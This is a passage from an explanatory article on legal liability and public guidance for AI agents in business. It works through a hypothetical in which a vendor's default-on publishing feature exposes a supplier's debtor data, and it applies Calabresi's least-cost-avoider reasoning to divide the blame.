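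Under the directive, a vendor normally isn't liable if the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. That defence fails if the defect came from a software update within the vendor's control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. A product isn't defective merely because a better version came out later, so if a vendor adds an approval setting in June, that doesn't by itself prove that the version sold in January was defective.

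### What public bodies expect

Several public bodies have published advice specifically about agents, most of it voluntary. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to encourage common standards, including for agents' security and identity. The public comments on agent security described earlier were part of the same effort.

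Singapore published a Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. Under the framework, organizations should limit agents' access and autonomy before deployment, make people meaningfully accountable, apply technical controls throughout an agent's life, and prepare employees to use agents responsibly. The limits on agents and the technical controls depend heavily on what the vendor offers.

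FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms, suggested in its December 2025 oversight report that firms consider how to monitor an AI agent's access, where to require a person's involvement and how to track the agent's actions. The report creates no new duties, but FINRA's existing supervision rules are binding. A firm whose agent sends misleading emails to clients would have to show that its supervision was adequate, regardless of what controls the vendor's console offered.

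| Source | Applies to | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Employer and vendor | Yes |
| EU AI Act | Employer and vendor | Yes, but the high-risk rules start in December 2027 |
| Commission's draft high-risk guidelines | Mainly vendors | No |
| Revised Product Liability Directive | Mainly vendors | Yes, through national laws, for products placed on the market from December 9, 2026 |
| California's AB 316 | Anyone who develops, modifies or uses AI | Yes, in civil cases there |
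| NIST's agent standards work | Vendors and organizations that use agents | No |
| Singapore's agentic AI framework | Organizations that deploy agents | No |
| FINRA's comments on agents | American brokerage firms | No, but its supervision rules are |

A court might still use voluntary guidance as evidence of what a careful company would have done. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) recommends that providers list an agent's external actions, data flows and connected systems, and the people it affects. An employer could start with the same list to find out which laws apply to its own agents.

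### A feature that nobody turned on

Suppose the linen supplier operates in the EU. On March 1, 2027, its vendor adds a feature that lets agents publish their results as web pages that anyone with the link can open. The feature is on by default, but the release notes mention it and administrators can turn it off. Neither the audit log nor the transcripts record the pages.

A few hours later, the analyst asks the agent to share the list of overdue accounts with the sales team. The agent publishes a page with 140 unpaid invoices, including contact names and mobile numbers, and the analyst forwards the link. On March 22, the owner of a small guesthouse uses a search engine and finds her debts listed on the page.

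| Party | What it could have done | What a court or regulator would ask |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Opened the link and noticed that the page was public | Had the employer explained the feature or given any training? |
| Supplier | Turned the feature off, or kept contact details away from the agent | Who reads the release notes? Did the task need mobile numbers? Why choose a product with incomplete records? |
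| Vendor | Left the feature off, limited pages to the supplier's staff, kept them out of search engines, or recorded them | Why was it on by default? What notice did customers get? Did anyone test what would happen with confidential data? |

The supplier has until March 25 to report the leak. Without a log, it can't tell who opened the page or whether its agents published other pages, so it may have to warn everyone on the list. The vendor's web servers may still hold records of visits, and the supplier should immediately ask the vendor to preserve them.

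Under the GDPR, the vendor's share of responsibility probably depends on whether the supplier instructed it to publish the page. The supplier would argue that it never asked for public web pages, so the vendor exceeded its instructions. The vendor would answer that the contract treats the supplier's use of the product's features as an instruction, and that the analyst asked the agent to share the list. If the supplier had agreed to such wording, its case would be weaker, though a regulator could still ask whether the vendor's security was adequate.

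The other laws would add little. The AI Act's logging duty wouldn't apply, because invoice reminders are unlikely to be high-risk and the high-risk rules wouldn't be in effect yet. The Product Liability Directive wouldn't normally cover a leak. The guesthouse owner would most likely claim from the supplier, who could then claim from the vendor only up to the limit in their contract.

Small changes to the facts would greatly affect how much blame each party bears. If the vendor had emailed every administrator 30 days earlier and the supplier had ignored the message, the supplier would look much more careless. If the vendor had provided no switch, the supplier could hardly be blamed for failing to use one, but a regulator might ask why the supplier kept giving the agent personal data after the feature arrived.

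### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should often place a loss on whoever could have avoided it at the lowest cost. That party then has a reason to prevent such losses, and society spends less on accidents and their prevention combined.

Suppose 10,000 companies have the new publishing feature, and each year one in 200 leaks data through it, at an average cost of $50,000. The 50 leaks cost $2.5 million a year. The vendor could make pages private by default for $200,000. Or each customer could spend three hours, at $60 an hour, reading about the feature and changing the setting, which would cost $1.8 million in total. Either precaution would cost less than the leaks, but the vendor's costs a ninth as much as the customers' and also protects customers who miss the announcement.

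The same reasoning makes the supplier, not the vendor, responsible for the reminder with the wrong balance. A sales manager had agreed to the late payment by phone, and the vendor couldn't have discovered that at any reasonable cost. The supplier could have prevented the mistake by having the analyst read the batch.

Vendors emphasize cases like the second one. The customer chose to deploy the agent, knows which data is confidential and decides what the agent can reach. A vendor that had to pay for every customer's mistakes would raise its prices for careful customers too, and a customer that expected the vendor to pay might take less care. These are good reasons not to make vendors pay for everything, but they are weaker for a feature the vendor switched on itself, because the customer may have chosen to deploy the agent before the feature existed.

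Customers answer that they can't use a control that doesn't exist. However careful the supplier was, it could not have put the published pages into the vendor's log. The vendor can reply that the customer could have switched the product off, as Syracuse University did with Cowork. But the customer would then lose the whole product to avoid one risk that the vendor could often remove with a single setting.

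Calabresi's principle is harder to apply after an accident than in an example, because the parties would have to estimate what each precaution would have cost, and the vendor has most of the information. Making the employer pay the guesthouse owner first avoids part of this problem, because the owner doesn't have to work out whose software failed. Under the principle, the employer could then recover from the vendor when a missing log or an unsafe default caused the loss. A court can weigh those failures when it divides fault, but a contract that caps the vendor's share will often already have settled how the two companies split the loss.
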